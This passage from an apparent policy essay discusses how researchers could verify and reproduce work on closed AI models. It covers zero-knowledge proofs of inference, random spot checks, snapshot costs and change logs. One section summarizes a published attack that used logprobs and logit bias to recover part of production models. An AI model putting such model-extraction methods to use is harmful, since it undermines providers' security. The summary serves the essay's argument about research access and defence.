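1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them.
2. For each reply, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced it.
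3. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, and learns nothing else about the weights.

If the provider kept the model available and could prove which weights produced each reply, two teams working a year apart could confirm that they had used the same weights. At present, only the owner of a closed model can know this. The proof would cover a search tool or a filter only if the provider included it in the computation. The provider would also have to fix the random seed in advance, because otherwise it could generate ten genuine replies and return the best one.

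Proofs are still expensive. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If cost rises in proportion, a study that uses $20 of computing would cost $1,400 to $1,900 with proofs. Even so, the prototype is already fast, handling 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. At that rate, 1,000 exchanges of 300 tokens each would take about 45 minutes. If the model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before each answer, the same study would take a little over a day.

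Researchers could reduce the cost by requesting proofs for a random sample of replies. Suppose a provider secretly sends 100 of 1,000 questions to a cheaper model. If the researcher receives all the replies and then requests proofs for 50 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the 50 came from the cheaper model is over 99%. Proving those 50 replies would add about 3.5 to 5 times the cost of the original study.

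### Which options do the companies' reasons rule out?

Logprobs can leak part of a model. The last step of the computation multiplies a hidden state of *d* numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Even with 100,000 tokens, the lists of scores can vary in only *d* independent directions, so someone who collects enough lists can count the directions and learn *d*. The lists also reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered both from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The API returned only a short list of logprobs, so they used a setting that raised the scores of chosen tokens to bring each token into the list in turn. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

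The attack is a good reason not to offer everyone unlimited logprobs for any token, but a weak one for refusing them to identified researchers who agree to a limit on requests, especially as it recovered only the last layer. OpenAI still returns logprobs for some of its models when reasoning is turned off.

Companies also worry that competitors will distill their models. Logprobs make each reply more useful for distillation, and the model's raw reasoning would too. But the text alone is enough to distill a model, and companies already sell it. The risk therefore justifies limits on how much a researcher can collect, and perhaps on publishing raw reasoning, but it isn't relevant to snapshots or change logs. Zero-knowledge proofs also add nothing that a competitor could train on.

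Security is the strongest reason for keeping the weights and some training details private. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. These concerns rule out public access to training data and unrestricted queries of hidden states, but not remote tests that return very little data. If each test returned one 32-bit number, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take at least 250 billion tests. A malicious script could still extract smaller secrets, so someone at the company would have to review the code. OpenAI already lets Goodfire analyze its models' internals under an agreement, which suggests that the obstacle is the cost of supervision rather than technical impossibility.

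Companies can also publish a change log without revealing their secrets. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter, it announced the date of the change, which hallucination researchers need most, but did not publish the filter.

The cost of running old models limits companies' ability to keep snapshots available. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but not to keep the models available to users. It said that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. For example, a model that occupies 16 chips, at an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, costs about $350,000 a year to run continuously. Loading it for one week each quarter would cost about $27,000 a year, plus staff time, and researchers could schedule their reruns for those weeks.
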